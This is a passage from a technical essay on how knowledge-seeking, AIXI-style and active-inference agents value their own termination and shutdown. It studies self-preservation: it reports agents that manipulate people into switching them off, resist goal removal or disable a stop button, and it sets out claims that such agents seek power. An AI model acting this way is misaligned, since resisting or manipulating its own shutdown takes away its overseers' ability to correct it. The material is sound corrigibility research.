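The main objection comes from Nate Soares and colleagues, who argued in 2015 that such a system would manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this would show only that the barriers were badly designed, and that the designers could learn from the failure and try again. In their example, a system that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to provoke a shutdown. Its designers could respond with a "slow shutdown", which first cuts its computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone. This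 reply is convincing only if the provocation does little damage. Goldstein and Robinson also mention a system that might use a bomb to destroy itself along with many people, and one that might try to destroy the world because it regards all its copies as itself.

An information-seeking agent that assigns termination a value of zero has no reason to provoke people into ending it. However, it has a reason to stop them from ending it as long as it expects to learn more. A shutdown-seeking system has no reason to prevent its own shutdown, but Goldstein and Robinson concede that it may resist attempts to remove its goal, because it would be less likely to shut down without that goal.

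They also suggest using negative rewards, following Martin and colleagues, to avoid a problem in training. A system rewarded for pressing a shutdown button might come to value pressing the button rather than shutting down. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button so it could keep pressing it. Negative rewards on every step avoid this because they don't depend on a button, but the system must treat termination as the end of its rewards, with a score of zero.

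Soares and colleagues proposed making an agent indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button by precisely balancing an ordinary goal against a shutdown goal. Goldstein and Robinson think that training a system to balance the two goals so exactly would be considerably harder than training it to seek shutdown.

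## Would an agent end itself for what its ending would reveal?

An information-seeking agent that assigns zero value to termination itself may still gain information from the event that causes it. It might run an experiment that destroys it just after it sees the result. It might test whether an action is deadly by trying it, in which case its death would answer the question. Or what it learned might survive in its notes or in another agent after it ends. The value of such an ending depends on who, if anyone, has the knowledge afterwards.

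### A fatal experiment with a visible result

Suppose the agent has the ten sealed boxes from earlier, each worth 0.2 bits, and can also run an experiment that reveals 1 bit and then ends it. The result arrives as an ordinary percept, and no percept follows it. Opening boxes doesn't help to answer the experiment's question. (None of the papers discussed here contains this example.)

An undiscounted agent opens all ten boxes and then runs the experiment, gaining 3 bits in total. Running the experiment first would give it only 1 bit, and never running it would give it 2. So the agent ends itself, but only after it has learned everything else.

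A discounting agent may not wait. Putting the experiment off by one step shrinks the value of its result from 1 bit to γ, which is a loss of 1 − γ. In return, the agent gets to open a box now, which is worth 0.2 bits. Waiting is therefore better if 0.2 is greater than 1 − γ, that is, if γ is above 0.8. If γ is below 0.8, the agent runs the fatal experiment at once. The comparison is the same however many boxes are left, so the agent either opens all of them first or none. Opening n boxes first is worth

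0.2 × (1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) + γⁿ

At γ = 0.8, this is exactly 1 bit for every n. Running the experiment immediately is worth 1 bit, while opening all ten boxes first is worth 1.65 bits at γ = 0.9 and 0.68 bits at γ = 0.7.

More generally, if the experiment yields F bits and each safe observation yields s, the agent runs the experiment first when γ is below 1 − s/F. This threshold rises with F, so a large enough result can lead even a patient agent to run the experiment first. If the experiment yielded 10 bits, the threshold would rise to 0.98.

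The impatient agent chooses an action that is certain to end it, but it still places a positive value on continuing. With γ = 0.7, it would give up as much as 0.45 bits to get the same result and survive, because it could then open the boxes. Only an agent that has already opened every box would give up nothing for a safe version of the experiment.

If safe observations never run out, an undiscounted agent with unlimited time puts off the experiment forever, just as it never collects the termination bonus discussed earlier. An agent with a moving horizon of two or more steps also keeps putting it off, while one with a fixed lifetime runs it on its last step.

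A shutdown that the agent can't prevent has a similar effect. If the agent knows that it will be stopped just before step 5, it opens three boxes and runs the fatal experiment at step 4. The shutdown would have kept it from opening the other boxes anyway, so it loses nothing by dying.

### When the ending is the only evidence

Now suppose that the agent has an untried switch and considers two hypotheses, each with a weight of 1/2. Under one, pressing the switch ends the agent before any percept arrives. Under the other, the switch does nothing, and the agent sees the same blank that it sees when it waits. There is nothing else to learn. Pressing the switch can teach the agent only that the switch is harmless, because the agent must survive to learn anything.

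The value of pressing the switch depends on how one models termination. (The values come from applying the published definitions to this example.)

| Model of termination | Contribution if harmless (bits) | Contribution if deadly (bits) | Value of pressing (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death is a percept | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The percept goes missing, nothing rescaled | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Leike and Hutter's Definition 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

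If death is a percept, pressing has two possible outcomes, and each rules out one hypothesis, so the agent gains 1 bit either way. If death produces no percept, the formula for V_I includes only the blank, which yields 1 bit but occurs with probability 1/2.

Definition 8, Leike and Hutter's published formula, rescales only the mixture. This gives the blank a probability of 1, the same as under the harmless hypothesis, so the logarithm of their ratio is zero. This result is hard to defend, because an agent that survives has eliminated one of its two hypotheses. The formula assigns that no value because the rescaled mixture is already conditional on survival. Rescaling the hypotheses as well wouldn't help, since the probabilities under the deadly hypothesis add up to zero and can't be rescaled.

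The two models of death are interchangeable for a reward-maximiser only because a designer can give the death percept a reward of zero. No designer can set the percept's information content, which depends on how likely each hypothesis made it. For a single action, treating death as a percept adds

Σ_ν w(ν) · L_ν · log₂(L_ν/L)

to the value, where L_ν is the chance of termination under hypothesis ν and L is the chance under the mixture. This quantity is never negative, and it is zero only if all the hypotheses that still have weight agree on the chance of termination. The equivalence therefore holds for a risk of known size, which is why the information-seeker placed no value on one. It fails when the agent is unsure how dangerous an action is. For the switch, the extra term is ½ × 1 × log₂ 2, or 0.5 bits.

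The choice of model can change what the agent does. Suppose the ten boxes are also available, and the agent can open them after pressing the switch if it survives. Let A be the value of pressing. Pressing before opening a box, instead of after, gains (1 − γ) × A. But it also reduces the value of that box from 0.2 to 0.1γ, because the agent opens it one step later and has only an even chance of being there to do so. The agent therefore presses first if

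(1 − γ) × A > 0.2 − 0.1γ

If death is a percept, the agent would end itself for what its ending would reveal when γ is below about 0.89. If the percept goes missing, it would do so when γ is below 0.75. Under Definition 8, it never would.

### Should knowledge that nobody holds count?

The argument against counting what the ending reveals is that information gain compares the agent's beliefs before and after a percept. If no percept arrives, the agent has no later beliefs to compare. Someone who knew the agent's prior and saw the agent stop could work out what the ending implied, but the agent itself would not hold those new beliefs.

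Counting the ending also makes the agent's values depend on how a designer labels death. Martin and colleagues add a single death percept, but the mathematics would also allow a red screen for one cause of death and a black screen for another. An action certain to kill the agent could then be worth a full bit if two equally likely hypotheses predicted different colours. Nobody would see either screen if the screens only represent the agent's absence.

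One might object that the fatal experiment earned full credit even though the agent held its result for only a single step. V_I rewards a bit when it arrives and gives nothing extra for keeping it. Moving the end from just after the result to just before it therefore removes all the credit. This isn't really arbitrary, though it may seem so, because the agent learns the result only if it survives to see it.

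A better argument for counting the ending is that otherwise the total gain depends on how one counts it. Suppose the agent knows the coin's bias but gives even odds to two hypotheses about the machine: that it is indestructible, or that each flip has a 1 per cent chance of ending the agent. A long enough run of flips settles which is true. If death is a percept, the expected gain over that run is 1 bit, whether one adds it up flip by flip or treats the run as a single observation. If death is not a percept, treating the run as a single observation gives 0.5 bits, but adding up the gains from each flip gives only about 0.0025.

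The discrepancy arises because each safe flip moves the agent's beliefs very slightly towards safety. The rule for adding up gains applies only when the agent can't predict which way its beliefs will move. Normally the small chance of the machine breaking would balance these movements, but the sum leaves out that possibility. On the first flip, the possibility of breaking accounts for 0.005 bits of expected information, and the possibility of surviving for about 0.00002.

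If we instead compared the agent's final beliefs with its initial ones, we would wrongly credit an agent that died on the 301st flip with about 0.7 bits for having become 95 per cent sure that the machine was safe.

If the goal is the agent's own learning, the case against counting the ending still seems stronger, because no learner is left to credit. But a designer who leaves the ending out also has to decide how to score beliefs that drift gradually. Wyeth and Hutter's utility functions for histories that end would let the designer count the ending or leave it out, as long as the choice is explicit.

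### An agent learns about danger only by surviving it

Martin and colleagues prove three theorems about how an agent's estimate of its own chance of death changes over time. They call an environment safe if the agent never has any chance of dying there, whatever it does, and risky otherwise. The theorems concern AIXI, although the first two also apply to agents with other priors.

Theorem 9 shows that if the true environment is safe and computable, the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step approaches the true value, zero, whichever actions it takes.

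Theorem 10 covers risky environments. It compares the true environment with a rescaled version that gives percepts the same relative probabilities but removes the risk of death. If the agent's class includes both, the weight of the true environment relative to the safe version never rises, and it falls each time the agent survives a risky step. This is because rescaling divides each percept's probability by the chance of surviving the step, so each step the agent survives multiplies the ratio of the true environment's weight to the safe version's by that chance.

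For the coin machine with a 1 per cent risk, each flip multiplies the ratio by 0.99. An agent that starts with even odds between this machine and an indestructible one gives the risky machine a weight of about 27 per cent after 100 flips and 0.65 per cent after 500. By then it puts its chance of dying on the next flip at about 0.0065 per cent, although the true chance is still 1 per cent.

Martin and colleagues call this result counterintuitive and explain it as an observation selection effect. Only the agent's own death could be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from that. Still, surviving 500 flips is evidence that the machine is safe, so the agent isn't reasoning badly. If the machine is risky, an agent has only a 0.66 per cent chance of surviving long enough to become this overconfident.

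Theorem 11 proves that AIXI's estimate of its chance of death approaches zero even if the true environment is computable and risky. The agent's predictions converge to those of the safe version, because the expected sum of the squared differences is at most ln 2 times the length of the shortest program for that version. But if the agent keeps flipping a coin in a machine with a constant 1 per cent risk, it will die with probability 1, so the endless run that the limit assumes has probability 0. In such cases the finite calculation above is more informative than the limit.

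The agent can still believe that it could die. Martin and colleagues give an example in which one action is always safe and another amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, and its safe actions give it no evidence about the cliff. It can therefore become certain that it will survive on its current path while still believing that jumping would kill it.

These results imply that an information-seeker becomes less willing to protect itself from risks it has repeatedly survived. After 500 flips, it would give up only about a 150th as much to remove the machine's 1 per cent risk as an agent that knew the true risk would.

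The effect on untried actions is different, and here an information-seeker departs from AIXI. AIXI leaves the cliff alone because jumping might cost it all its future reward. For an information-seeker, the uncertainty about the cliff is something left to learn. Let p be the probability it gives to the jump being deadly. If death is a missing percept, jumping is worth

(1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

which is 0.5 bits for p = 0.5, 0.33 for p = 0.9 and 0.07 for p = 0.99. All of these are more than zero, which is what staying put is worth once there is nothing else to learn. So the agent will eventually jump even if it is 99 per cent sure that doing so will kill it. It has nothing to lose, and in the unlikely event that it survives, it will gain 6.6 bits.

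The value function suggests how to reconcile this with the finding by Orseau and colleagues that the information-seeking agent learns the consequences of actions it doesn't take. If an untried action stayed uncertain, it would keep its value, and the agent would try it once it had nothing better to do. An agent that could drop a stone off the cliff and watch it land would normally do that first, but if no safe observation can settle the question, it can only find out by jumping.

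### Knowledge that outlives the agent

V_I measures changes in the agent's own beliefs, so an agent that maximises it gains nothing from a note it will never read. A different agent might want knowledge to exist in the world, no matter who has it. Suppose an agent has opened all ten boxes but hasn't written anything down. If it values only its own knowledge, it now accepts termination. If it values knowledge in the world, it will give up as much as 2 bits to survive until it has written its notes. But if all ten boxes are still closed and another agent is about to open them, the agent that values knowledge in the world accepts termination, while the one that values only its own knowledge resists.

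The two goals also lead to different values for the fatal experiment and the untried switch. The table assumes that an observer starts with the same uncertainty as the agent, that the agent has nothing else to learn, and that it records the result if it survives. (These values again come from no published source.)

| Situation | Value for the agent's own knowledge (bits) | Value for knowledge in the world (bits) |
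|---|---|---|
| Fatal experiment, only the agent sees the result | 1 | 0 |
| Fatal experiment, an observer also sees the result | 1 | 1 |
| Untried switch, nobody watching | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Untried switch, an observer watching | 0.5 | 1 |

Counting an agent's death as evidence makes sense when an observer is there to learn from it. An agent that wants knowledge to exist in the world could reasonably end itself to inform a colleague.

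Knowledge in the world is harder to define. The goal has to specify a reader, with its own hypotheses and prior. If it only measured how much information physical objects carry about the facts, opening a sealed box would achieve nothing, because the box already carries complete information about the colour of its ball. It would be better to score the weight that the reader ends up giving to the truth, as far as the agent can judge, than to measure only how far the agent's notes move the reader's beliefs, since false notes can move them as far as true ones.

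The goal is also awkward to state in the ordinary agent-environment loop, where utility depends on the agent's history and the history stops when the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who acts on the game from outside and can't be overwritten by it. A theory of knowledge that outlives the agent has to treat the agent as part of the world.

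In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) let the environment compute the agent, so the agent's program and memory are parts of the environment, which can change or destroy them. The utility function can score any part of the environment the designer chooses, or all of it. They illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. One utility function gives a point for each step on which a "heart" pattern in the agent stays intact. Another counts the cells that are on anywhere in the grid. An agent maximising this count might do best by destroying itself, if that left more cells on.

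A utility function for knowledge could take either form, though Orseau and Ring don't discuss one. Wyeth and Hutter aren't convinced that the model is a useful theory of intelligence, because it makes so few assumptions. A similar objection applies here, because a designer can use the model to reward knowledge anywhere in the world, but the model doesn't specify which arrangements of cells are knowledge.

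Surviving and leaving notes differ less than they seem to if an agent's memory is part of its environment. The agent's knowledge is then also a record, which the program that runs at the next step will read. This raises the question of whether a copy of the agent would count as the same learner.

*Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, Laurent Orseau's chapter in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider, 2014), studies this question for reward-maximisers. At each step, the agent can stay where it is for a reward of R′ or have itself copied to another location. The copy receives a reward of R, while the original receives nothing and is deleted one step later. An agent that identifies with its location refuses to be copied whenever R′ is positive. An agent that identifies with its memory gives equal weight to the futures of both copies, and it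 agrees only if

R > R′ × (2 − γ)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, the agent agrees to be copied only if R is more than 11 times R′. The threshold is so high because each copying halves the weight of everything that follows, even though the doomed original lasts only one more step. If the environment moves the agent without leaving an original behind, the same agent agrees whenever R is greater than R′.

Ordinary AIXI takes whichever option has brought the higher reward, because it never expects to be the copy that gets deleted. Every AIXI that faces the choice has survived every earlier copying, which is the same selection effect as in Theorem 10.

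Applying the equal-weight rule to information gives an odd result. Suppose an undiscounted agent with ten closed boxes can have itself copied once, after which the original is deleted before it learns anything. The copy could still learn all 2 bits, but under the rule the plan is worth 1 bit, because the copy's future is averaged with the original's. An agent that values knowledge in the world would be indifferent to the plan, since the same 2 bits get learned either way. If two copies learned the same fact, that agent would count it only once.

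Similar agents can matter even if they are not exact copies. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, agents hold beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, and they treat their own choices as evidence of what similar agents will do. Suppose two such agents each have an untried switch of the same kind, and both want only for someone to know whether it is deadly. The best plan is for one to press while the other watches, which is worth 1 bit. But if each expects the other to make the same choice, pressing means both press at once, and if the switches are deadly, nobody is left to know it. Pressing is then worth only 0.5 bits, unless the agents can choose different roles, such as by drawing lots.

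## How does this differ from an agent whose persistence is built in?

A knowledge-seeking agent has less reason to keep running as it exhausts what it can learn. Other agents have a reason that doesn't depend on learning, because evolution or a designer has given them an expectation of staying alive. The main theory of such agents is active inference, which treats perception, learning and action as forms of Bayesian inference. Active inference agents usually also seek information, so comparing them with knowledge-seeking agents isolates the effect of the built-in expectation.

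### Survival as an expectation

Active inference comes from the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's account of how living things persist. Every organism can survive only in a narrow range of conditions. A fish, for example, has to stay in water. Lundh (2026), in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, quotes this example from the textbook of the same name by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston.

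A living fish is nearly always in water, so if its model of the world reflects the life of a fish, being on land is very improbable under that model. The surprise of an observation is ln(1/P), where P is its probability under the model, so a fish that keeps its surprise low stays in water. Organisms usually can't calculate their surprise directly, so on Friston's account they minimise free energy, which is never lower than the surprise and is easier to compute.

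An agent can lower its free energy by changing its beliefs to fit its observations, or by acting so that its observations fit its beliefs. In the second case, its beliefs work as goals. For example, an agent that expects to be warm but feels cold will move towards heat. In active inference, these goal-like beliefs are called prior preferences. They are a probability distribution over observations, and the agent prefers the observations it considers more probable.

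Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, build one such agent for a simulated frozen lake, a grid of nine squares with a frisbee on one and a hole in another. They set the log preference at 4 nats for the frisbee and −4 for the hole. (A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Only the difference of 8 nats matters, and it means the agent expects the frisbee e⁸, or about 3,000, times as strongly as the hole.

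### Expected free energy

To choose a plan, the agent has to evaluate observations it hasn't made yet. It does this with expected free energy, which Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, trace to work by Friston and colleagues in 2015. In the notation used for knowledge-seekers, the expected free energy of a policy π for one step is

G(π) = −Σ_e ξ(e) · D(e) − Σ_e ξ(e) · ln P(e)

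The sum containing D(e) is the expected information gain, the same V_I that the information-seeking agent maximises. The other sum is the expected log preference, where P(e) is the probability of percept e under the prior preferences, and it serves as the reward. Both sums have a minus sign, so a lower G is better. For a longer plan, the agent adds up G over every step to its horizon.

Many of these agents then choose a plan at random, with probability proportional to e^(−G). If one plan's G is 1 nat lower than another's, the agent is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it.

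The formula works as intended only if death is one of the possible percepts. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so every percept contributes zero or less to the expected log preference. If termination produced no percept, it would contribute zero, the highest possible score. An agent with nothing to learn would then prefer termination, like the reward-maximiser with negative rewards in Martin and colleagues' Theorem 8. The examples below therefore use a death state with its own percept and preference.

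### The price of a risk of death

Suppose that the agent distinguishes only being alive from being dead, and that death is 5 nats less preferred. Its prior preferences then give death a probability of about 0.7 per cent, 148 times less than life. (This example and the numbers that follow from it apply the published formula and appear in none of the papers.) Let a be the log preference for being alive. A plan with a known risk q of death has an expected log preference of

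(1 − q) × a + q × (a − 5) = a − 5q

The agent therefore favours this plan over a safe one only if it brings more than 5q nats of extra information. At a 1 per cent risk, the plan must bring more than 0.05 nats, or 0.07 bits, extra. The agent would accept a risk of up to 14 per cent to learn the bent coin's bias for certain, which would give it 1 bit. It would accept certain death only for more than 7.2 bits.

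Suppose the coin machine has a 1 per cent chance of killing the agent at each flip, while waiting is safe. If the agent counts the 5 nats once, it flips until heads or tails leads by two and then waits forever, because resolving the remaining doubt isn't worth the risk. An information-seeking agent that discounts the future keeps flipping until the machine kills it, because it still learns something from every flip and nothing from waiting.

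The loss from death also accumulates over time. If the agent's plan covers four more steps, it loses 5 nats at each step it is dead, so a risk q of dying now carries an expected loss of 20q nats. The survival agent is similar because it scores 1 for every step on which its code is intact. Without a horizon or discounting, the total loss would be infinite, so Millidge and colleagues keep the horizon finite.

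If the agent's preferences give death a probability of exactly zero, the logarithm of that probability is minus infinity. Any plan with a chance of death then has an infinite G, which no finite amount of information can offset. If every plan carries some risk of death, they all have an infinite G and the agent has no basis for choosing between them. An agent with a broad class of hypotheses would nearly always be in this position, because each action would be deadly under some hypothesis that has a little weight.

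In practice, designers set the preference probability of death close to zero, but not exactly zero. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, distinguish soft preferences, which spread the probability over several states, from hard ones, which put nearly all of it on a single state and leave the others close to zero. Even a hard preference imposes only a finite penalty. If death has a preference probability of 10^(−16), it is about 37 nats less preferred than life, so a 1 per cent risk of death for one step carries a penalty of 0.37 nats. The expected information gain from the first flip of the bent coin is almost exactly the same. With a finite horizon, then, enough information can outweigh a risk of death unless death's preference probability is exactly zero.

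An agent that picks plans at random, favouring those with lower G, can also choose death by chance. Suppose it looks one step ahead and chooses at each step between a safe plan and certain death, neither of which teaches it anything. If the safe plan's G is 5 nats lower, the agent chooses death 0.7 per cent of the time, which gives it a 49 per cent chance of dying within 100 steps. An agent that always takes the plan with the lowest G avoids this.

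### Flat preferences

At the other extreme, the agent has no preference among observations, so the expected log preference is the same for every plan and only information gain affects the choice. Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) show in *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* that active inference without preferences reduces to optimal Bayesian design, the statistical theory of choosing the most informative experiment. If they instead remove the information gain, the agent maximises expected utility.

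The frozen-lake simulations included an agent with flat preferences. It knew which two squares held the frisbee and the hole, but not which was which. Visiting either square ended the episode and resolved this uncertainty equally well, so the agent fell into the hole about half the time. It scored 50 out of 100 on average, while the agent with preferences scored 99.9. Sajid and colleagues call the first agent's behaviour very sensible for an information-seeker. They add that over repeated episodes it would know everything at the start and lose its purposeful behaviour.

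Falling into the hole ended only the episode, and the agent carried what it had learned into the next one. The result is still a small working example of an agent accepting an ending, because the agent didn't avoid the hole when the hole was informative and had no reason to avoid it once there was nothing left to learn.

Strong preferences can instead limit what an agent learns. Torresan and colleagues trained agents to cross a grid of nine squares over 200 short episodes. Those with hard preferences for a particular square at every step all reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards, but they learned less about the grid than agents that had only a final goal. These agents made more mistakes but eventually discovered all six routes.

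### Where the curiosity comes from

The two kinds of agent would be more alike than the formula suggests if a drive to persist automatically produced curiosity. Supporters of active inference have argued for something close to this. They reason that an agent that minimises free energy now must expect to keep doing so, and because its future observations are uncertain, it has to minimise expected free energy.

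Millidge and colleagues found in 2020 that the conclusion doesn't follow. Ordinary free energy penalizes moving beliefs away from the prior. When they extended it into the future in what they consider the natural way, the result discouraged exploration. Expected free energy differs from this extension by an information-gain term, which makes the agent curious.

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, give a more positive account. An agent can pursue its preferences by maximising the expected log preference, which leads it to aim for whatever it prefers most. Or it can try to make the whole distribution of its future observations match its preferences, by minimising the divergence

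Σ_e ξ(e) · ln(ξ(e)/P(e))

This divergence equals minus the entropy of the agent's future observations, minus the expected log preference. An agent that minimises it therefore seeks future observations that are varied as well as preferred. Some of the variety it expects comes from not knowing which hypothesis is true, so seeking variety leads it to seek information.

The rest of the variety is noise. An agent with flat preferences that minimises this divergence is the entropy-seeking agent. Expected free energy adds a penalty for noise, called the ambiguity term, which cancels the noise part of the variety and leaves information gain. The two active-inference objectives therefore differ in the same way as Orseau's 2011 agent and its 2013 successor.

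An agent that minimises its divergence from a preferred distribution that includes death would, oddly, choose some risk of death over perfect safety. In the 5-nat example, the agent's preferences give death a probability of 0.7 per cent, so it would choose a risk of exactly 0.7 per cent. Human subjects show a milder version of this behaviour, called probability matching. Millidge and colleagues describe in the 2021 paper how people offered one option that pays 90 per cent of the time and another that pays 10 per cent often choose the worse one about a tenth of the time.

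Expected free energy avoids the problem only if information means information about fixed facts, such as the coin's bias. Active inference usually also counts information about the changing state of the world. If the agent's own survival is part of that state, the agent gets credit for finding out whether it is still alive, and a 0.7 per cent risk looks slightly better than none. The cost of 5q still applies, but for very small risks the credit is larger. (This too is a calculation from the formulas.)

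*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) proved that minimising ordinary free energy can yield plans with low expected free energy if the designer adds two kinds of prior to the agent's model. Preference priors describe the outcomes the agent wants, and epistemic priors favour informative plans. Planning and perception then share one objective, but the designer still adds curiosity and the wish to persist separately, so an agent can have either without the other.

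### The dark room

The best-known objection to the free-energy principle is that an agent seeking to avoid surprise should find a dark, unchanging room and stay there. Thornton, Friston and Clark debated it in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012), written as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher.

Friston, as the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the agent's model. Suppose an agent's prior preferences give light a probability of 99 per cent and darkness 1 per cent. In the dark room it can predict its next observation perfectly, but each step still has a surprise of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, compared with 0.01 nats in the light, so the agent leaves. An animal adapted to caves would have the opposite preferences and stay, and Friston points out that such animals exist.

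Thornton, as the theorist, objects that this makes the principle compatible with almost anything. He imagines four surprise-minimising camera robots at a football match. A pink blob appears in the corner of their images. One robot crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. Another expects images to consist of blobs, so it does nothing. A third expects chequered textures and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The last recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

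Friston answers that selection would favour the robot with the lowest average surprise in its environment. Clark, as the philosopher, replies that someone first has to specify the robots' job and the period over which to average surprise. He also doubts that the principle could identify a single best inhabitant of a wood that many species share.

Another reply relies on curiosity. *Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) answers a new version of the objection by Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone. An agent that minimises expected free energy over a long period gains from reducing its uncertainty about the world, so it leaves the dark room to explore, even if this increases its prediction errors for a while. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has recently raised the objection again, and Lundh gives a similar answer, that a person who enters a dark room turns on the light.

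Curiosity can explain why an agent leaves a dark room, but not why it stays out once it has explored everything outside. By then, an agent with flat preferences would be indifferent between staying out and going back, just as a knowledge-seeker is indifferent to a dead end when nothing remains to be learned anywhere. Friston's explanation for why the agent stays out depends entirely on the agent's preferences. Under the same mathematics, an agent could expect darkness, or its own termination, and seek it.

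*The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) makes a related criticism of the idea that agents leave the dark room because they are optimistic about what is outside. An agent that sought dark rooms would be just as "optimistic", because it would expect to find itself in one.

### Description or motive?

The free-energy principle starts from the fact that living things persist. Critics ask whether it gives any of them a reason to persist. In the 2012 conversation, Friston accepts that the principle contains a deliberate tautology, the same one as in natural selection, and calls it "just a characterization of biological systems that exist". He also compares it to the principle of least action in physics. A river obeys that principle without wanting to, so the comparison alone supports the critics.

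One reply is that the agent's model contains the motive. Lundh quotes Parr, Pezzulo and Friston as arguing that a model that only copied the outside world would let the organism drift along with it, so the model must also specify the conditions the organism needs. They call this the prescriptive side of inference. Lundh takes them to be recognizing that values can't be reduced to beliefs, and finds it hard to see how a bacterium could have the beliefs the theory ascribes to it.

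A different reply is based on consistency. *From self-organizing systems to subjective temporal extension* (2024) restates the argument that if a system minimises free energy, its only consistent belief about itself is that it does, and it will therefore tend to adopt plans with low expected free energy. But "low" is relative to the system's preferences. An agent that gave death a higher preference probability than life would prefer termination and be just as consistent. Few such organisms would survive, which explains why living things prefer life but doesn't show that a machine must.

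Seth and colleagues regard the free-energy principle as an untestable framework for producing testable models. Others dispute its physics. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accept the results of one technical critique, which concerned linear systems, but argue that these results don't undermine the principle. Neither defence bears directly on motive, because a framework can be fruitful and its equations correct without giving a particular agent a reason to continue existing.

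*The Dialectics of Free Energy Minimization* (2019) holds that an organism isn't trying to reach any final state, because its goal is to keep minimising free energy. A knowledge-seeker, by contrast, can finish learning, as when one flip of a two-headed coin settles the only open question.

The dispute matters less than it might seem for predicting what an agent will do, because preferences that a designer writes into expected free energy affect the agent's choices in the same way as a reward. The free energy principle explains why evolved agents would tend to have a strong preference for survival, but that preference makes an agent resist termination wherever it came from.

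### Preferences that change

In most models, the designer fixes the agent's preferences in advance. Torresan and colleagues note that active-inference agents generally can't learn what they should do, but they cite exceptions, including an agent by Sajid and colleagues (2019) that can learn its preferences from the outcomes it achieves. This agent comes to prefer what is familiar, and Sajid and colleagues point out that it may settle into behavior that earns very little reward.

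This kind of learning makes persistence revisable in principle, but the agent's own experience is one-sided because it never lives to observe its own death. As a simple illustration, not taken from the papers, suppose an agent sets its preference for each outcome in proportion to how often it has seen it, starting as if it had seen life and death once each. At first it has no preference between them. After 147 steps alive, it has counted life 148 times and death once, so it prefers life by 5 nats. As in Martin and colleagues' Theorem 10, the agent's experience comes only from survival, and here that experience makes survival more valuable to it.

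This preference keeps growing, but ever more slowly, and it is always finite. The agent could lose it by seeing endings that it survived and remembered, as in the frozen lake, or if its designer let it learn from what happens to other agents. But if death's preference probability starts at zero, Bayesian updating can never raise it.

### The two kinds of agent compared

As an active-inference agent learns, its information gain shrinks and its preferences determine more of its behaviour. Millidge and colleagues (2021) expect that in a deterministic environment, given good enough inference, minimising expected free energy will eventually amount to maximising expected log preference. A knowledge-seeker instead becomes more indifferent as it learns. So the two agents may behave alike early on, when both are exploring, and differ most when they know their environment well.

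The table compares an information-seeking agent with two active-inference agents. All of them look ahead a fixed number of steps without discounting and choose the best plan, and death would leave four steps still to count. Information here means information about fixed facts. (The entries are calculations from the definitions.)

| Situation | Information-seeking agent | Death 5 nats less preferred | Death has preference probability 0 |
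|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing left to learn | Accepts termination | Gives up to 20 nats to prevent it | Gives any finite amount to prevent it |
| Fatal experiment worth 1 bit, nothing else to learn | Runs it | Refuses, unless it yields more than 29 bits | Refuses, whatever it yields |
| Shutdown beyond the horizon | Accepts it | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Unavoidable shutdown within the horizon | Learns what it can first | Delays it and learns what it can | Can't rank its plans |

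When nothing is left to learn, an active-inference agent has no information to give up in order to persist, so it would give up other preferred outcomes instead. It might accept hunger or cold, for instance, if its preferences covered them.

The fatal experiment here happens early enough that the agent is dead for four steps within the horizon. If the agent could run it on the last step it counts, it would see the result while still alive, and the calculation would include none of its time dead. With a fixed lifetime, even the agent that gives death zero probability would then run the experiment on its last step.

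Built-in persistence, like the survival agent's, doesn't extend past the horizon. An agent with a moving horizon therefore starts to resist a distant shutdown only when the shutdown falls within that horizon.

In the earlier box example, the stop button ends the agent just before step 5, and disabling it takes one step. If the agent's lifetime ends with step 5 anyway, it can open four boxes whether or not it disables the button, so the information-seeking agent is indifferent. But the agent with a 5-nat preference disables the button, because otherwise it would be dead during step 5.

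### Universal agents and empowerment

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) apply active inference to the universal agent AIXI, recasting its planning as minimising expected free energy. They argue that Self-AIXI, a variant that learns partly by predicting its own actions, would seek power even where power brings no extra reward.

Their argument relies on empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next, defined as the largest possible mutual information between those actions and the states that follow. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* had already brought empowerment and other motivations into active inference in 2018. Hayashi and Takahashi treat seeking empowerment as a form of curiosity, but an agent that seeks empowerment has a very different attitude to termination from one that seeks knowledge.

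Suppose that an agent knows the bent coin's bias and has nothing else to learn. It can still flip or wait, and the next percept, a coin face or a blank, reveals which it did. Its empowerment is therefore 1 bit at every step. In a death state, all actions lead to the same percept, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that seeks empowerment would resist termination here for as long as it counted future steps, whereas an information-seeking agent would give up nothing. It doesn't need a preference for being alive, because it loses all its influence when it dies. (Hayashi and Takahashi don't discuss this example.)

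It is less clear that AIXI seeks empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi estimate empowerment with a formula that subtracts the distance between the policy Self-AIXI predicts for itself and the optimal policy. This distance goes to zero as the agent learns, and they conclude that the agent is maximising its empowerment. But a smaller distance only makes the estimate more accurate. It doesn't lead the agent to situations where its actions have more influence. If the highest rewards were in a room where it could do almost nothing, AIXI would still go there.

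## What happens to exploring agents when exploration can end them?

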